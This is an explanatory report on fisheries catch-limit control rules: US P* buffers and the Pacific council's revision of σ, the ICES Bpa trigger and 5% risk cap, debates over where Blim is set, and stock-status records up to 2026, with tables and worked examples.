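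*Fine-tuning the ABC control rule for Mid-Atlantic fisheries* (Wiedenmann 2019) used simulation to test eight rules on scup, summer flounder and butterfish. The rules differed in their maximum P* and in how P* changed as biomass declined. The economic study compared the trade-offs of additional rules for summer flounder and considered what they implied for the other two species. The council adopted a version that allowed larger catches when stocks were large. For the invented cod, the ABC rises by 7% at 80,000 tonnes and by 16% at 200,000 tonnes.

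The North Pacific council combined biology and economics in a single model for red king crab in Bristol Bay, Alaska. Punt, Siddeek and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the impact of buffers to account for scientific uncertainty*, started from the problem that an assessment measures only part of the error in the catch limit. They therefore simulated the fishery under buffers of different sizes and recorded five results for each:

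- the catch in the short and in the long term
- revenue, with future income discounted
- the probability that the catch exceeded the true limit
- the probability that mature male biomass fell below half the level that produces the maximum sustainable yield

The model had to account for the fact that boats targeting the crab may keep only males, that other fisheries catch some crab by accident, and that the state of Alaska and the federal government share control. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Buffers to Account for Scientific Uncertainty* (2011), a research note from the government's Alaska Fisheries Science Center, the economists also forecast crab prices and their uncertainty, and the council based its decision for this stock on the results.

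For crab stocks with enough data, the council recommended a P* of 0.49, together with a process for adding the uncertainty that assessments miss. For the crab stocks it knew least about, it recommended a flat 10% cut. A P* of 0.49 by itself reduces the catch by only 0.9% if σ is 0.36 and 3.5% if σ is 1.44. The formula's buffer stays small under any plausible allowance for missing uncertainty, so a larger buffer has to come from the scientific committee, which can recommend a lower ABC. The committee has generally done so, with buffers of 10% or more.

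### Where a larger buffer stopped helping

Most of these studies compared a few rules for one region. In *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management*, Mildenberger, Berg and colleagues (2022) tested more than 80 rules, comparing the US type of buffer with the type of rule ICES uses. They simulated an anchovy that lives for up to 4 years, a haddock that lives for up to 8 and a Greenland halibut that lives for up to 27. Each stock had a 35-year history that included a period of overfishing. A control rule then set catches for another 35 years, using a fairly simple assessment of noisy catch and survey data.

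One group of rules used a buffer for uncertainty. Each assessment produced a probability distribution for the catch that corresponds to FMSY, and managers took a lower percentile of it instead of the median they would use without a buffer. Taking the 45th percentile is equivalent to using a P* of 0.45, except that σ comes from the current assessment and so grows when the data get worse. For haddock, σ was typically 0.43 but rose to 0.55 when the error in the surveys doubled, which moved the 25th percentile from 25% below the median to 31% below it.

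Another group used a biomass threshold, below which managers reduced fishing mortality in proportion, as in the ICES rule.

The table gives a relative yield and a risk score for each rule. The scores are useful for comparing rules, but they do not measure how often overfishing occurs. Without a buffer, for example, halibut had a risk score of only 0.098 even though fishing mortality was typically 17% above FMSY.

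| Rule | Anchovy: yield, risk | Haddock: yield, risk | Greenland halibut: yield, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer or threshold | 0.80, 0.321 | 0.99, 0.182 | 1.04, 0.098 |
| 45th percentile | 0.80, 0.272 | 0.98, 0.168 | 1.03, 0.087 |
| 25th percentile | 0.74, 0.155 | 0.91, 0.128 | 0.96, 0.058 |
| 5th percentile | 0.50, 0.082 | 0.69, 0.086 | 0.76, 0.041 |
| 1st percentile | 0.34, 0.062 | 0.52, 0.072 | 0.60, 0.037 |
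| Threshold at half of BMSY | 0.89, 0.233 | 1.02, 0.109 | 1.06, 0.056 |
| Threshold at BMSY | 0.88, 0.182 | 0.96, 0.082 | 1.00, 0.040 |
| Threshold at twice BMSY | 0.77, 0.112 | 0.78, 0.073 | 0.79, 0.035 |

Moderate buffers caused fairly small losses in yield. At the 25th percentile, the three stocks yielded 8% to 9% less than without a buffer, while the risk score fell by 30% for haddock, 41% for halibut and 52% for anchovy. The yield fell by much less than the catch limit did in any one year because the uncaught fish grew and bred.

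Very large buffers gave little extra protection. Moving from the 5th to the 1st percentile reduced the halibut yield by another 21% and lowered the risk score only from 0.041 to 0.037. For haddock, it reduced the yield by 25% and lowered the score from 0.086 to 0.072. Higher thresholds showed the same pattern. Raising the haddock threshold from BMSY to twice BMSY reduced the yield by 19% and the risk only slightly. No buffer could remove all of the risk, because a stock that begins in poor condition takes time to recover even with very little fishing, and recruitment can fail for reasons unrelated to fishing.

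Buffers as small as those on the west coast did not prevent overfishing for two of the three species. At the 45th percentile, typical fishing mortality was still 6% above FMSY for haddock and 12% above it for halibut. Halibut mortality fell to about FMSY only at the 35th percentile. If the assessments had been right on average, the median would have kept mortality at about FMSY, so the first part of the buffer offset bias in the assessments.

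For haddock and halibut, a threshold at BMSY gave a slightly lower risk score than the 5th-percentile buffer, with much higher yields (0.96 instead of 0.69 for haddock, and 1.00 instead of 0.76 for halibut). Yields were higher because a threshold reduces the catch mainly when the stock is small, while a buffer reduces it every year, including years when the stock is large and in little danger. The comparison favours thresholds somewhat, because the simulated stocks started overexploited.

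Thresholds also make catches less steady, which the table doesn't show. Haddock catches varied about 40% more from year to year with a threshold at BMSY than with no buffer, and about three times as much as with no buffer when the fishery closed whenever the stock was below BMSY. With the 25th percentile, they varied about 10% less than with no buffer. A processing plant or a crew may prefer a smaller but steadier catch.

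Combining the two approaches worked well for anchovy. A threshold at BMSY with the 45th percentile had a risk score of 0.154, almost the same as the 25th percentile alone, but yielded 15% more. The Mid-Atlantic policy also combines them, since its buffer grows as the stock shrinks. A P* that doesn't vary with stock size, or New England's constant 75%, gives up more catch for the same protection unless the council adds a threshold.

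Most of New England's groundfish assessments also have retrospective errors, according to the Gulf of Maine Research Institute (2021), which used simulations to review the groundfish rules after the council began the review. Other simulations of these fisheries showed that such errors caused unintended overfishing, and that correcting them might do more good than finding the best control rule. For the invented cod, a rule that sets fishing at 75% of FMSY gives a catch of about 78% of the OFL. An assessment that overestimates the stock by 30% uses up that whole buffer.

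### Why the Pacific council revised σ

In June 2010 the Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientists told it that their σ of 0.36 might increase once they had studied other sources of error. The revision took almost nine years. The council's *New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), a briefing for its March meeting, described two analyses whose results could replace the old figure.

The first analysis, *Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management* (Privitera-Johnson, 2019), measured disagreement in the OFL itself to address errors in FMSY and in the forecast, which the original σ left out. Privitera-Johnson took two or three assessments of the same stock and projected the OFL forward from each, using the same starting year (1998, 2003 or 2008). For bocaccio, a rockfish, she used the 2009, 2011 and 2015 assessments. If one assessment gives an OFL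 of 800 tonnes for 2005 and another gives 1,250, they differ by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, and σ summarizes such differences over many years and stocks.

She ran the projections three ways: with average recruitment, with random variation in future recruitment, and with both that variation and uncertainty about past recruitment. The random versions matter because two assessments that both use average recruitment will give similar results, and both may be wrong.

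Like the original method, this one does not capture errors that all the assessments share, but comparing assessments has become a common way to decide how large buffers should be. *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*, from the Lenfest Ocean Program, describes a study that used the variation among assessments of the same stock to look for a minimum buffer.

The second analysis dealt with the age of forecasts. Scientists cannot assess every stock every year, so the council often sets catches from forecasts that are several years old. The real stock can drift further from the forecast each year if recruitment is unexpectedly good or bad. Under the old rule, a ten-year-old forecast got the same buffer as a new one.

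### The new values

In March 2019 the council adopted a larger σ that also increases every year. The National Marine Fisheries Service gave the resulting buffers for a P* of 0.45, and the σ values in brackets are calculated from those buffers.

| | Good data | Moderate data |
|---|---|---|
| Old buffer, any year | 4.4% (0.36) | 8.7% (0.72) |
| New buffer, year 1 | 6.1% (0.50) | 11.8% (1.00) |
| New buffer, year 5 | 7.8% (0.65) | 15.1% (1.30) |
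| New buffer, year 10 | 10% (0.84) | 19% (1.68) |

To recover σ from a buffer, the formula is turned around. A buffer of 6.1% leaves 93.9% of the OFL, and z is −0.126 for a P* of 0.45, so σ = ln(0.939)/(−0.126) = 0.50. The figures for later years fit a simple rule, in which σ grows each year by 7.5% of its starting value:

σ in year t = σ in year 1 × (1 + 0.075 × (t − 1))

For stocks with poor data, the starting value of σ rose from 1.44 to 2.0. The council still doubled σ from one class of data to the next, a ratio that had not been measured.

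If the ACL equals the ABC, the revision lowers the legal catch for a stock with good data by about 2% in year 1 and 6% in year 10, compared with the old buffer. For a stock with moderate data, the reductions are 3% and 11%. The reductions are larger when the council is more cautious. With a P* of 0.40 and moderate data, they are 7% in year 1 and 21% in year 10.

The change in the probability of overfishing is much smaller. If 0.50 is the right σ for a stock with good data, the old buffer of 4.4% carried a risk of 46.4% instead of the intended 45%. The revision corrected an error of only 1.4 percentage points because the probability hardly depends on σ when P* is close to 0.5.

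### The dispute over phasing in the change

The council's advisory panel of fishermen and processors accepted the new method as the best available science but asked for more time. It objected that lower limits protect against possible overfishing but not against "lost potential economic and community opportunities". The council's management team, which works out the details of the regulations, also wanted time to plan, and illustrated the effects with black rockfish, canary rockfish and arrowtooth flounder. The burden was heaviest where boats already caught nearly their full limit and the data were moderate or poor.

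In June 2019 the National Marine Fisheries Service compared six ways to soften the cuts. The most direct was to assess stocks more often, because a full or updated assessment returns σ to its year-1 value. The growing σ therefore creates an incentive to collect new information, but government scientists could not do many more assessments. A quicker update that only replaces assumed catches with actual ones does not reset σ, but it can still raise the OFL if boats have caught less than the forecast assumed.

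A related option was to assume lower future catches in the forecasts. If boats usually take half of their limit, a forecast that assumes they take all of it underestimates the future stock. But this option helps least in fisheries that use their whole limit, which are the ones the cuts hurt most. Raising the ACL towards the ABC was similarly limited, since the two were already equal for many stocks.

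Two other options were to phase in the cuts, either case by case or through a permanent rule that spreads a reduction over up to three years. For a stock with moderate data, a P* of 0.40 and a ten-year-old assessment, the ABC would fall from 83% of the OFL to 65%. In three equal steps it would fall to 77%, then 71%, then 65%, and the probability of overfishing would be about 44% in the first year and 42% in the second, instead of 40%. The agency rated the risk of a phase-in rule as low to moderate. It warned that the delay could harm some stocks, and wanted the council to decide in advance which stocks, such as depleted ones, would not qualify.

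The agency objected most strongly to raising the maximum P*, which was then 0.45. For a stock with good data, an increase to 0.464 looks trivial but would have restored the old buffer in year 1, cancelling the whole revision. An increase to 0.49 would have reduced the buffer to 1.25%, well below its old size. The agency considered raising the maximum the least transparent option and the riskiest for the fish, and wrote that the council should not adjust parts of the control rule to negate legitimate changes in the science.

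The objection is sound if the council treats P* as a true probability, because a better estimate of σ then gives no reason to change it. But if the council picked 0.45 because it liked the resulting catch, a larger σ lowers that catch, and members can reasonably ask to reconsider P*. If they raised it, they would have to say openly that they accept more risk.

The agency expected the new σ values to lower catch limits starting in 2021. The council was still using these values, including the yearly increase, to set groundfish limits for 2025 and 2026.

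## 2010 to 2026: the ICES 5% rule and the dispute over where the limit lies

While US councils were choosing their values of P*, ICES began to use Bpa as a trigger for automatic cuts in fishing. It also added a 5% cap on the chance that fishing at the target rate takes a stock below Blim. Both safeguards work only if Blim is set correctly, and since 2021 scientists within ICES have disagreed about whether it is.

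### Bpa becomes a trigger

At a 2002 UN summit in Johannesburg, governments called for rebuilding fisheries to their maximum sustainable yield. According to *Consistency and Robustness testing of candidate reference point systems*, a working paper by Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, ICES added this aim to its precautionary system in 2009. The EU wrote it into law in 2013. FMSY became the target for healthy stocks, although the 1995 UN agreement treats it as a limit.

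The sliding rule cuts fishing mortality in proportion to spawning biomass once biomass falls below MSY Btrigger. In principle, this trigger is the 5th percentile of the range of spawning biomass expected under fishing at FMSY. Winker and colleagues pointed out that greater uncertainty about this range lowers its 5th percentile, so a stock must decline further before managers reduce fishing. For most stocks, ICES instead uses Bpa, which rises with uncertainty.

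Northeast Arctic cod is a simple example of the rule. The Institute of Marine Research's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2026* gives a Bpa of 460,000 tonnes and a forecast spawning biomass of about 325,000 tonnes, or 71% of Bpa. The management plan allows a fishing mortality of 0.40 at Bpa, so the rule gives 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.283 and a catch of 214,765 tonnes. But the plan sets the catch at the average of three years' forecast catches, which rise each year. The advised catch is therefore 269,440 tonnes, about a quarter more than the sliding rule alone gives.

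The mackerel stock was so small that the sliding rule was not enough. FMSY is 0.191, and spawning biomass in 2025 was about two thirds of MSY Btrigger and below Blim. The table shows three of the options ICES calculated for 2026.

| Basis for the catch | Fishing mortality | Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance of being below Blim in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMSY | 0.191 | 435,390 | 65% |
| FMSY reduced in proportion to biomass | 0.127 | 299,010 | 57% |
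| An even chance of being above Blim | 0.072 | 174,357 | 50% |

ICES advised the lowest of the three, 70% less than it had advised for the previous year. ICES (2025) attributed the change to the decline of the stock, the lower fishing mortality needed to bring it back to Blim, and a revised assessment.

The figures also show that one year's catch limit can do little for a stock in this condition. Each tonne left in the sea adds about 0.8 tonnes to the 2027 stock. If we extend the table to a catch of zero, the chance of being below Blim is still about 40%.

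### A 5% cap on FMSY

The trigger limits the damage once a stock is small, and the cap is meant to make small stocks rare. ICES tests a fishing mortality by simulating the stock, usually with a program named EQSIM. EQSIM draws each year's recruitment at random around a curve fitted to past data and adds errors to the fishing mortality. In a typical 200-year run, scientists discard the first 150 years so that the stock's present size doesn't affect the result, then check how often spawning biomass is below Blim in the remaining 50.

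FP.05 is the highest fishing mortality that keeps this probability at or below 5% in any single year. Scientists also find the rate that gives the largest median long-term catch, and FMSY is the lower of the two. ICES applies a similar test to management plans, and according to its *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*, all plans evaluated since 2013 have had to meet it.

This 5% differs from the 5% in the Bpa formula, which covers only the chance that an error in one estimate hides a stock at its limit. The cap also covers runs of poor recruitment, so it comes closer to what managers want to avoid. But the simulations usually use a default value of 0.212 for the error in fishing mortality, much as ICES used a typical range for σ in 1998.

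ICES later redefined Fpa as FP.05. The old Fpa was Flim reduced for error in the estimate of fishing mortality. It was not connected to the new 5% test, so a stock's FMSY could pass the test and still exceed Fpa. The same advice would then be precautionary by one standard but not by the other. Under the new definition, FMSY can no longer exceed Fpa. For mackerel the two are equal, which suggests that the 5% cap determines the FMSY target.

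Some scientists objected to how ICES calculates the new Fpa. The simulations assume that managers will follow the sliding rule whenever a stock falls below its trigger. Cutting fishing in bad years makes a higher rate acceptable in good ones, and Albertsen and colleagues found that including the rule raised FMSY by 12% on average. If managers then ignore the rule, the stock is fished at the higher rate without the cuts that justified it. This is a real possibility for mackerel, because the countries that fish it have not agreed on a long-term strategy.

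### Five percent in the long run and next year

The long-run figure applies only to a stock fished at FMSY for many decades. If a stock is already small, its chance of being below Blim next year can be far above 5%.

In the Baltic Sea this became a legal question. The EU's management plan uses ranges of fishing mortality with the long-run cap built in, but Article 4.6 also requires ministers to set catches so that the probability of a stock falling below Blim is less than 5%. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries (part 1)* (2024) argued that people confuse the two requirements. For central Baltic herring in 2024, ICES's headline advice gave catches of 41,706 to 52,459 tonnes. A table further down showed a 29% chance of the stock being below Blim in 2025, even with the smallest of these catches. In December 2023 a senior European Commission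 official had told a parliamentary committee to read only the first four lines of the advice.

ICES has since clarified its wording. In 2022 it described the cap as a probability of no more than 5% "in any single year". By April 2024 it had added that the figure comes from long-term simulations of a stock in equilibrium. In its June 2026 advice on greater silver smelt, a deep-water fish caught around the Faroe Islands and west of Scotland, ICES (2026) warned in a footnote that the short-term and long-term probabilities are not comparable.

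The critics are right about what the 5% means, but applying it to the next year also has a drawback, because the test can be impossible to meet. ICES reported that the herring would fail it even if nobody fished. For such a stock, catches of 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes both fail, so the test can only support closing the fishery. ICES left ministers to decide whether Article 4.6 took priority. Environmental groups wanted a firmer position from the scientists. In July 2025, 29 organisations supported a series of briefings on catch limits for the EU and the UK. FishSec's *“Best available” is not good enough* (2025), one of the briefings, dealt with shortcomings in the scientific advice.

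### How a limit can be too low

In November 2021 ICES held the first of three workshops on its reference points. Albertsen and colleagues, who published the results in 2022, compared the limit, Blim, of each of 69 well-studied stocks with B0, the spawning biomass the stock would have if nobody fished it. Blim ranged from 1.3% to 38% of B0, and for about half of the stocks it was below 10%. Their method tends to underestimate B0, so the true percentages may be smaller.

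This spread arises mainly because ICES still bases many limits on past biomass. According to Winker and colleagues, Blim was the lowest observed biomass for 41% of 77 stocks. It came from segmented regression, the two-line fit that ICES published in 2003, for only 14%. A limit set at the lowest observed biomass may be higher than necessary if boats fished lightly in the years on record, and far too low if they had depleted the stock before records began.

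In a study of 51 stocks of small open-water fish, summarised at the workshop, the estimate of Blim changed with the method, the length of the record, and whether the stock had been growing or shrinking. The researchers warned that without clear guidelines for choosing a method, scientists make a subjective decision that nobody else can see.

Suppose the invented cod has a B0 of 400,000 tonnes and its reproduction suffers below 70,000 tonnes. The records cover only years of heavy fishing and show no clear pattern, so scientists set Blim at the lowest observed biomass, 20,000 tonnes. With the usual multiplier of 1.4, Bpa is 28,000 tonnes. Managers could keep the stock just above Bpa every year and still leave it at less than half the biomass below which reproduction suffers.

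A larger buffer is a poor way to correct a wrong Blim. To raise Bpa to 70,000 tonnes, scientists would have to use a σ of 0.76, although they have no evidence that their stock estimates are that imprecise. Better surveys would make the problem worse, because they would reduce σ and move Bpa closer to the wrong limit. Scientists could also widen the buffer to cover random error in Blim, but they would need to know the size of that error, which the lowest observed biomass does not show.

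The 5% cap fails for the same reason. A simulated stock rarely falls to 20,000 tonnes, so even a high fishing mortality passes the test. Albertsen and colleagues found that a Blim well under 10% of B0 made the cap ineffective for most stocks. The simulations also commonly assume that recruitment stays level until the stock falls to Blim, so a lower Blim makes the simulated stock more resilient and can raise the estimate of FMSY. A single mistake about the limit can therefore make the trigger, the cap and the target all wrong in the same direction.

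The Allee effect would make such a mistake more serious. Participants discussed estimates that the effect begins at 15% to 25% of B0 in exploited stocks, and at 10% to 25% in cod. Many ICES limits are below these ranges, so a stock could start to decline faster before it reached its official limit.

### Limits based on unfished biomass

Other fisheries bodies avoid the dependence on history by setting limits as a share of B0 or of BMSY. In New Zealand, which has two such limits, managers must prepare a rebuilding plan if a stock is more likely than not to be below the "soft" limit, and consider closing the fishery if the stock is more likely than not to be below the "hard" limit. When they test a control rule by simulation, the stock may have at most a 10% chance of falling below the soft limit and a 2% chance of falling below the hard limit.

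The table applies several of these limits to the invented cod, which has a B0 of 400,000 tonnes and a BMSY of 160,000. The figures come from the overviews by Albertsen and colleagues and by Winker and colleagues.

| Where | Limit | Invented cod (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, soft limit | 50% of BMSY or 20% of B0, whichever is higher | 80,000 |
| New Zealand, hard limit | 25% of BMSY or 10% of B0, whichever is higher | 40,000 |
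| Canada, provisional default | 40% of BMSY | 64,000 |
| Indian Ocean tunas, interim | 40% of BMSY | 64,000 |
| Main tunas of the western and central Pacific | 20% of B0 | 80,000 |
| Eastern Pacific tunas | Size at which recruitment is halved, about 7% of B0 | 27,000 |
| ICES, median stock | About 10% of B0 | 40,000 |

The median ICES limit is about the stock size at which New Zealand considers closing a fishery, but the points at which managers start to reduce fishing differ more. The median MSY Btrigger is 14% of B0, or 56,000 tonnes for the invented cod. New Zealand starts to reduce fishing mortality before a stock falls to its soft limit of 80,000 tonnes, and Canada does so at 80% of BMSY, or 128,000 tonnes.

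These percentages are conventions that scientists base partly on experience with other stocks, and they do not show where a particular stock's reproduction begins to fail. The limit for eastern Pacific tunas shows that other bodies are not always more cautious than ICES. The advantage of a fixed percentage is that a long period of overfishing does not by itself lower the limit.

### A test on 68 stocks

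The first workshop also tested how well the ICES rule works when scientists are wrong about reproduction. The researchers simulated each of 68 stocks 250 times over 60 years and judged the results by the last ten years. They gave every stock a recruitment curve like the one Rosenberg and Restrepo used, in which recruitment declines gradually as the stock shrinks. They set catches with the official ICES values and with several alternatives. The simulated scientists knew the exact size of the stock, so any failure came from the reference points or from the delay between data and catch.

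The ICES rule was the least robust of those tested. It typically overestimated FMSY by about 30%. It produced the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of stocks falling below the limits used in the test, and the median chance of a stock being above BMSY was under 20%. One alternative, which aimed to keep each stock at 40% of B0, underestimated FMSY by about 40% but gave larger long-term catches than the ICES rule at a much lower risk.

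Fishing too hard has a more lasting effect on catches than fishing too lightly. It shrinks the stock, so later catches come from fewer fish, and rebuilding takes years of smaller catches. If boats fish too lightly, they can still catch many of the fish they left.

The ICES rule was at a disadvantage because its values came from different assumptions about recruitment than those used to simulate the stocks. This does not fully explain its poor result, since one of the better alternatives also used two straight lines for recruitment, with Blim kept between 10% and 50% of B0. Combined with a cautious fishing mortality, that alternative gave the highest long-term catches and the second-lowest risk.

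The ICES rule also did much better for herring, sardine and sprat than for cod-like fish and flatfish. Its 5% cap had lowered FMSY for 11 of the 12 stocks in the first group, but for only 30% of the cod-like stocks and 25% of the flatfish. This supports the view that the cap can work if Blim is high enough.

Albertsen and colleagues recommended that scientists estimate Blim from recruitment data only where the data show a clear break, and otherwise set it at perhaps 10% to 25% of B0. They also recommended replacing direct estimates of FMSY with more cautious substitutes, calculating the 5% cap without the sliding rule, and dropping Bpa and Fpa. Scientists would report a biomass target and set the trigger at either a fraction of that target or a multiple of Blim.

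### The replies of the second workshop

The second workshop met online in January 2022 with 58 participants. ICES recorded four concerns about these proposals. One was that about two thirds of the well-studied stocks would get a limit based on B0, and participants did not agree that such simple rules should replace the existing ones. Another was that the simulations used the same type of recruitment curve for every stock, whereas ICES experts choose a curve case by case. Participants also noted that ICES's simulations already produce a lower FMSY than a calculation without random variation.

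They also doubted that anyone could estimate B0 for stocks with a long history of fishing. New Zealand's fisheries are young enough that scientists have a plausible idea of the unfished stock, but this is difficult for North Sea cod. Albertsen and colleagues had conceded that their B0 is a model result for current conditions and may not match any stock that ever existed. This objection is serious for a stock with a Blim near 10% of B0, but it matters much less for the lowest limits. If scientists put Blim at 1.3% of B0 and their B0 is twice the true value, Blim is still only 2.6% of the true B0.

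Finally, some participants feared that by setting a biomass target, scientists would be making a management decision, because such a target expresses what managers want from a fishery. ICES had made the same distinction in 1998, when it left managers to decide how much risk to accept. But aiming for FMSY also implies a biomass, BMSY, even if ICES does not report it.

Winker and colleagues brought the meeting a new simulation of 64 stocks, in which they tested limits, targets and triggers together. Participants wanted more work on the simulation before ICES adopted conclusions from it. They also disagreed about how to allow for crowding, which affects recruitment in 68% of ICES stocks and growth in 54%. If fish grow faster when there are fewer of them, a stock can support heavier fishing than a model without this effect suggests. Participants ended the workshop without a consensus on a new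 framework and called for a third meeting.

### The delay between data and advice

In 2024 the third workshop calculated reference points for more than 20 stocks. Its report, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* (Jacobsen, Aristegui-Ezquibela and colleagues), recommended a compromise on Blim. ICES would keep its classification of stocks but define the types more precisely, and stop using the lowest observed biomass for one of the main types. Scientists would check whether each Blim was plausible by expressing it as a percentage of B0. If it was not, they could set Blim directly as a percentage of B0. Blim should always be above the point where an Allee effect begins, if that point can be estimated. Unlike those at the first workshop, participants wanted to keep the sliding rule in the calculation of the 5% cap.

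They also recommended that ICES account for the delay between collecting data and acting on it when it calculates FMSY and Fpa. EQSIM leaves out this delay, so its simulated managers react to a decline immediately.

Suppose the invented cod stock weighed 100,000 tonnes in the last year with data. Scientists expect no change, but poor recruitment reduces the stock to 72,000 tonnes by the year of the catch. With a trigger of 100,000 tonnes and an FMSY of 0.3, they advise a catch of 25,900 tonnes, which is 36% of the actual stock and a fishing mortality of 0.45. Managers who knew the true size would have reduced fishing mortality to 0.22 and allowed a catch of 14,000 tonnes.

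Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, measured the effect on four stocks that ICES had recently reassessed. They tested the FMSY from EQSIM in a simulation that included the delay, assessment errors and more of the original model's structure. For three of the four, the chance of falling below Blim was above 5%. The table shows the FMSY that each method gave. Its last two columns show a much lower fishing mortality, which reduced long-term catch by 4% to 5%, and the gain in spawning biomass compared with fishing at FMSY.

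| Stock | FMSY from EQSIM | FMSY with delay | Lower fishing mortality | Gain in spawning biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 77% |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 | 0.260 | 80% |
| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 | 0.214 | 20% |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 50% |

Both the delay and EQSIM's simplifications may have contributed. For example, EQSIM cannot represent males and females separately, whereas the anglerfish assessments do. For pollack, though, both simulations used the same stock structure, and FMSY still fell by 15%.

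Winker and colleagues simulated only four stocks, and only one version of each. They also added errors to the true biomass instead of repeating the whole assessment every year, which may understate the risk. But fuller simulations of five North Sea stocks in 2019 had also found that some of the official fishing rates broke the 5% rule. For whiting, the highest fishing mortality that met the rule was 0.10 to 0.11, while the official FMSY was 0.172. For herring, the figures were 0.22 and 0.26. For cod and saithe, FMSY itself met the rule, but the upper end of the range that ICES offered to managers did not.

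Winker and colleagues proposed that ICES phase out EQSIM, which it has used for more than 75% of its well-studied stocks, and treat FMSY as an upper limit. Jacobsen and colleagues also found benefits in fishing below FMSY, but they could not find a lower target equivalent for all stocks. They said the main drawback was a short-term loss of catch.

That loss can be large. If managers cut fishing mortality for the invented cod from 0.3 to 0.18 when the stock is at 200,000 tonnes, the first year's catch falls by 36%, from 51,800 to 32,900 tonnes. The catch recovers only as the stock grows, and a boat owner with a loan to repay may not be able to wait. Winker and colleagues suggested lowering fishing mortality in steps under a management plan, which would spread the loss over several years but also delay the gain.

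### What ICES has changed

In February 2026 Gaichas, a vice-chair of ICES's advisory committee, explained the US buffers to the committee. US councils already set catches below the FMSY level, as Winker and colleagues want ICES to do, but the usual US buffers are much smaller than the cuts in the Winker paper. With a σ of 0.36, a council would need a P* of about 0.10 to reduce the invented cod catch by 36%.

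ICES has adopted some of the workshops' ideas stock by stock. In its 2025 reassessment of the four stocks, it set Blim at 10% of B0 for white anglerfish and 15% for blackspot seabream. For pollack, it used the spawning biomass of a single year, 2020. When Winker and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, ICES was still using EQSIM for new reference points while discussing how to phase it out.

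## The record to 2026: whether stocks stayed above their limits

By late 2026 ICES had used its precautionary reference points for about 28 years, and US councils had used compulsory catch limits for about 15. In both areas boats now overfish a much smaller share of stocks than they did in the 2000s. The record on stock size is weaker, because some stocks have stayed small or kept shrinking even after boats cut their catches.

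### US stocks

NOAA Fisheries (the National Marine Fisheries Service) keeps one list of stocks subject to overfishing and another of overfished stocks, whose biomass is below a minimum, usually half of BMSY. For the invented cod, which has a BMSY of 160,000 tonnes, that minimum would be 80,000 tonnes, above its Blim of 70,000 tonnes.

The counts below come from NOAA Fisheries' summary of the 2023 figures, its *Status of Stocks 2024*, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018).

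| Year | Stocks on the overfishing list | Stocks on the overfished list |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | 35 |
| 2023 | 21 | 47 |
| 2024 | 23 | 42 |

In 2009, before most of the new catch limits took effect, 41 stocks were subject to overfishing. By the end of 2024, that number had fallen by almost half, to 6% of the 372 stocks that NOAA Fisheries could assess for overfishing. But more stocks were overfished in 2024 than in 2017, and they made up 16% of the 263 stocks with a known biomass status at the end of 2024.

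Councils that use P* often accept a 40% to 45% chance of overfishing, so 6% looks surprisingly low. One reason is that boats often catch less than they are allowed to. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) found that groundfish catches from California to Alaska averaged 57% of the limit.

Another reason is that for many stocks NOAA Fisheries simply compares the year's catch with the overfishing limit. Boats stayed within their catch limits for about 91% of stocks in 2024, but comparing catch with a limit cannot reveal the scientific error that the buffer is meant to cover.

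The rebuilding record is mixed. Between 2000 and 2024, 51 stocks recovered to their target size. Pacific bluefin tuna reached its target ten years early, after several countries agreed to catch less and the stock grew much faster than scientists expected. Another 48 stocks were still in rebuilding plans. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, cites a government analysis in which 65% of the stocks in such plans were stable or shrinking. Rebuilding also depends on how early managers cut catches. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* (Benson, Cooper and Carruthers, 2016) found that lowering fishing mortality as a stock shrank generally rebuilt simulated stocks faster than holding it at 75% of FMSY.

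### Northeast Atlantic stocks

STECF, a scientific committee that advises the European Commission, found that 67% of Northeast Atlantic stocks were fished above FMSY in 2003 and 20% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of stocks outside "safe biological limits" fell from 80% to 39%, counting any stock with biomass below Bpa or fishing mortality above Fpa. Such a stock has lost its safety margin but may still be well above Blim, so the 39% cannot be compared with the 5% risk that ICES accepts.

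The next table shows how the two standards overlapped in 2023.

| | Fished at or below FMSY | Fished above FMSY |
|---|---|---|
| Inside safe biological limits | 26 stocks | 4 stocks |
| Outside safe biological limits | 10 stocks | 10 stocks |
| Unknown | 33 stocks | 4 stocks |

Among the known cases, the ten stocks that matter most for the buffers were outside safe limits even though boats fished them no harder than ICES recommends in the long run. Since ICES no longer sets FMSY above Fpa, nearly all of them must have had a biomass below Bpa. Some were probably still recovering from earlier overfishing, but whiting west of Scotland, sole in the Bay of Biscay, and sole in the Kattegat and nearby waters had fallen below Bpa only since 2021.

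According to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), boats fished 31% of stocks above FMSY in 2024. Part of the increase from 20% may be an artefact, because STECF changes its list of stocks from year to year and has been revising its methods. STECF considers the long-term trends more reliable than the exact levels. The Commission also reported that biomass grew by about 37% between 2003 and 2022, though not in the Baltic Sea, where some stocks declined further.

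These counts also leave out most of the stocks that scientists know little about. ICES advises on 247 stocks, and about half of them lack the data for a full assessment. STECF could compare only 50 stocks with both Bpa and Fpa. STECF gives every stock the same weight, so a small sole stock counts as much as the whole mackerel stock.

### Stocks that recover on paper

A stock can leave the overfished list without growing. In 2020 scientists set a target of 12,322 tonnes of spawners for winter flounder off southern New England and the Mid-Atlantic. The stock was so far below this that it had only about a 5% chance of reaching the target by 2023, even if nobody fished. Two years later they recalculated the target using only recruitment since 2002, a period when few young fish survived, and it fell to 3,314 tonnes. The stock no longer counted as overfished, and managers declared it rebuilt, although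 the New England Fishery Management Council's workshop *Background Materials* (2026) still describe its condition as poor.

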